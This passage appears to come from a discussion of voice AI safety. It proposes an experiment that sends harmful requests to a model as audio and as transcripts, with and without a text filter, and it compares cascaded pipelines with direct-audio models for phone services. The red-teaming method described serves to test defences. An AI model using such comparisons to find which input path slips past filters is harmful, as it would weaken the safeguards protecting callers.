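One experiment would separate the two kinds of advantage by giving the same model harmful requests as recordings and as transcripts, first with no filter and then with the same text filter. If attacks succeeded less often on transcripts in the unfiltered test, that would mean removing the sound makes the model itself safer. If a difference appeared only after the filter was added, the pipeline would just be easier to filter. The recordings should include noise, several speakers and real distress, and the scoring should count missed emergencies as failures.

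A pipeline is the more cautious choice for a bank's phone line, where the words are usually enough. A service that has to respond to tone has a better reason to use direct audio, but it then needs audio classifiers on both sides of the call as well as transcript filters.
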